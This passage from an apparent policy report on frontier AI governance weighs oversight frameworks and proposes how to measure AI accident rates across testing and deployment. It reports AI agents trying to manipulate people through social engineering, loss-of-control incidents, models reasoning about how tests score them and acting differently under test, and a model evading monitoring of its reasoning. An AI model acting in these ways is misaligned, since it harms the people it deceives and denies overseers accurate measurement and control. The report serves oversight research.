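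Oversight continues after a model is released. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to review the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them when further training or new connections raise the risk. This fits the assumption that runners-up also pose a danger, because a released system can become more dangerous later.

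The White House accord of September 2026 has the opposite strengths. Six American technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). These commitments apply to how a company works, so they can cover models in training and internal use. But they are voluntary and don't bind companies that did not sign, such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

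OpenAI's first steps under the accord cover only part of its work. In November it named four organisations as assessors, and METR's assessment focuses on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks. That is a sensible place to start under the frontier hazard assumption. Safety researchers complain that the assessors' access is narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Sydney Von Arx, says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement.

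OpenAI's policy mixes two of the assumptions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. This implies that danger comes from deployment until a system is strong enough to be dangerous in the laboratory. After the July incident, the company went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

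Rules about release can increase the danger if development itself is dangerous. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway called for mandatory testing before release and a ban on selling models that fail, according to the Hindustan Times. Most of the 2026 harm happened during such testing. Mandatory tests could still keep dangerous systems off the market, but a regulator that demands more of them without regulating how companies contain the models would create more occasions for accidents.

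### What to measure

Accident counts exist, but they rarely come with any measure of how much work produced them. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The later period includes OpenAI's first disclosure, which may have led people to report more. AISI recorded 19 cases of agents trying to manipulate people, known as social engineering, of which 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can turn these counts into accident rates without knowing how many tests each model took.

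Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A company with the same rate that reviewed only 47,000 runs would have a 37% chance of finding none, so finding none means little unless the review was large. Anthropic's rate is per run, not per month, and covers only tests where Claude could have reached the internet. Training and internal use would need separate figures.

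With comparable data, researchers could test the assumptions through a simple formula for a developer's monthly accident rate:

h_i = k_i × f(A_i) × v_i^η.

Here k_i measures how poorly the developer controls its systems, f describes how the danger depends on its capability A_i, and v_i is its speed. The exponent η sets how strongly the danger depends on speed.

The most informative comparison is between a leader and a follower that reaches the same capability some months later. If the follower has about as many serious accidents per run as the leader had at that capability, the additive assumption holds. If it has almost none, with controls similar to the leader's, the frontier-hazard assumption looks better. Researchers would also need to record severity, because small and severe accidents may follow different patterns.

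We can infer η from how a developer's monthly accident rate changes when it slows down. Suppose a company that has eight comparable accidents a month halves its pace, so it takes twice as long to reach the same capability.

| Accidents per month at half speed | η | Accidents before it reaches the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Twice as many |
| 4 | 1 | The same number |
| 2 | 2 | Half as many |

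The first row is pure state risk and the second is pure step risk. The 11-day halt at OpenAI was too short to provide this evidence, and OpenAI was changing its controls at the same time.

Investigators need to know whether accidents at several companies came from the same contractor, the same training method or unrelated mistakes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the behaviour came from particular training runs. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

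Accident records should state the phase, such as testing or deployment, in which each accident happened, since rates measured in one phase may not apply in another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes a study of models that often reason about how a test will score them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so test results can overstate the danger of a released product. Recorded accident rates can also be too low. Zvi points out that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and a developer that relies on such monitoring could record fewer accidents while having more.
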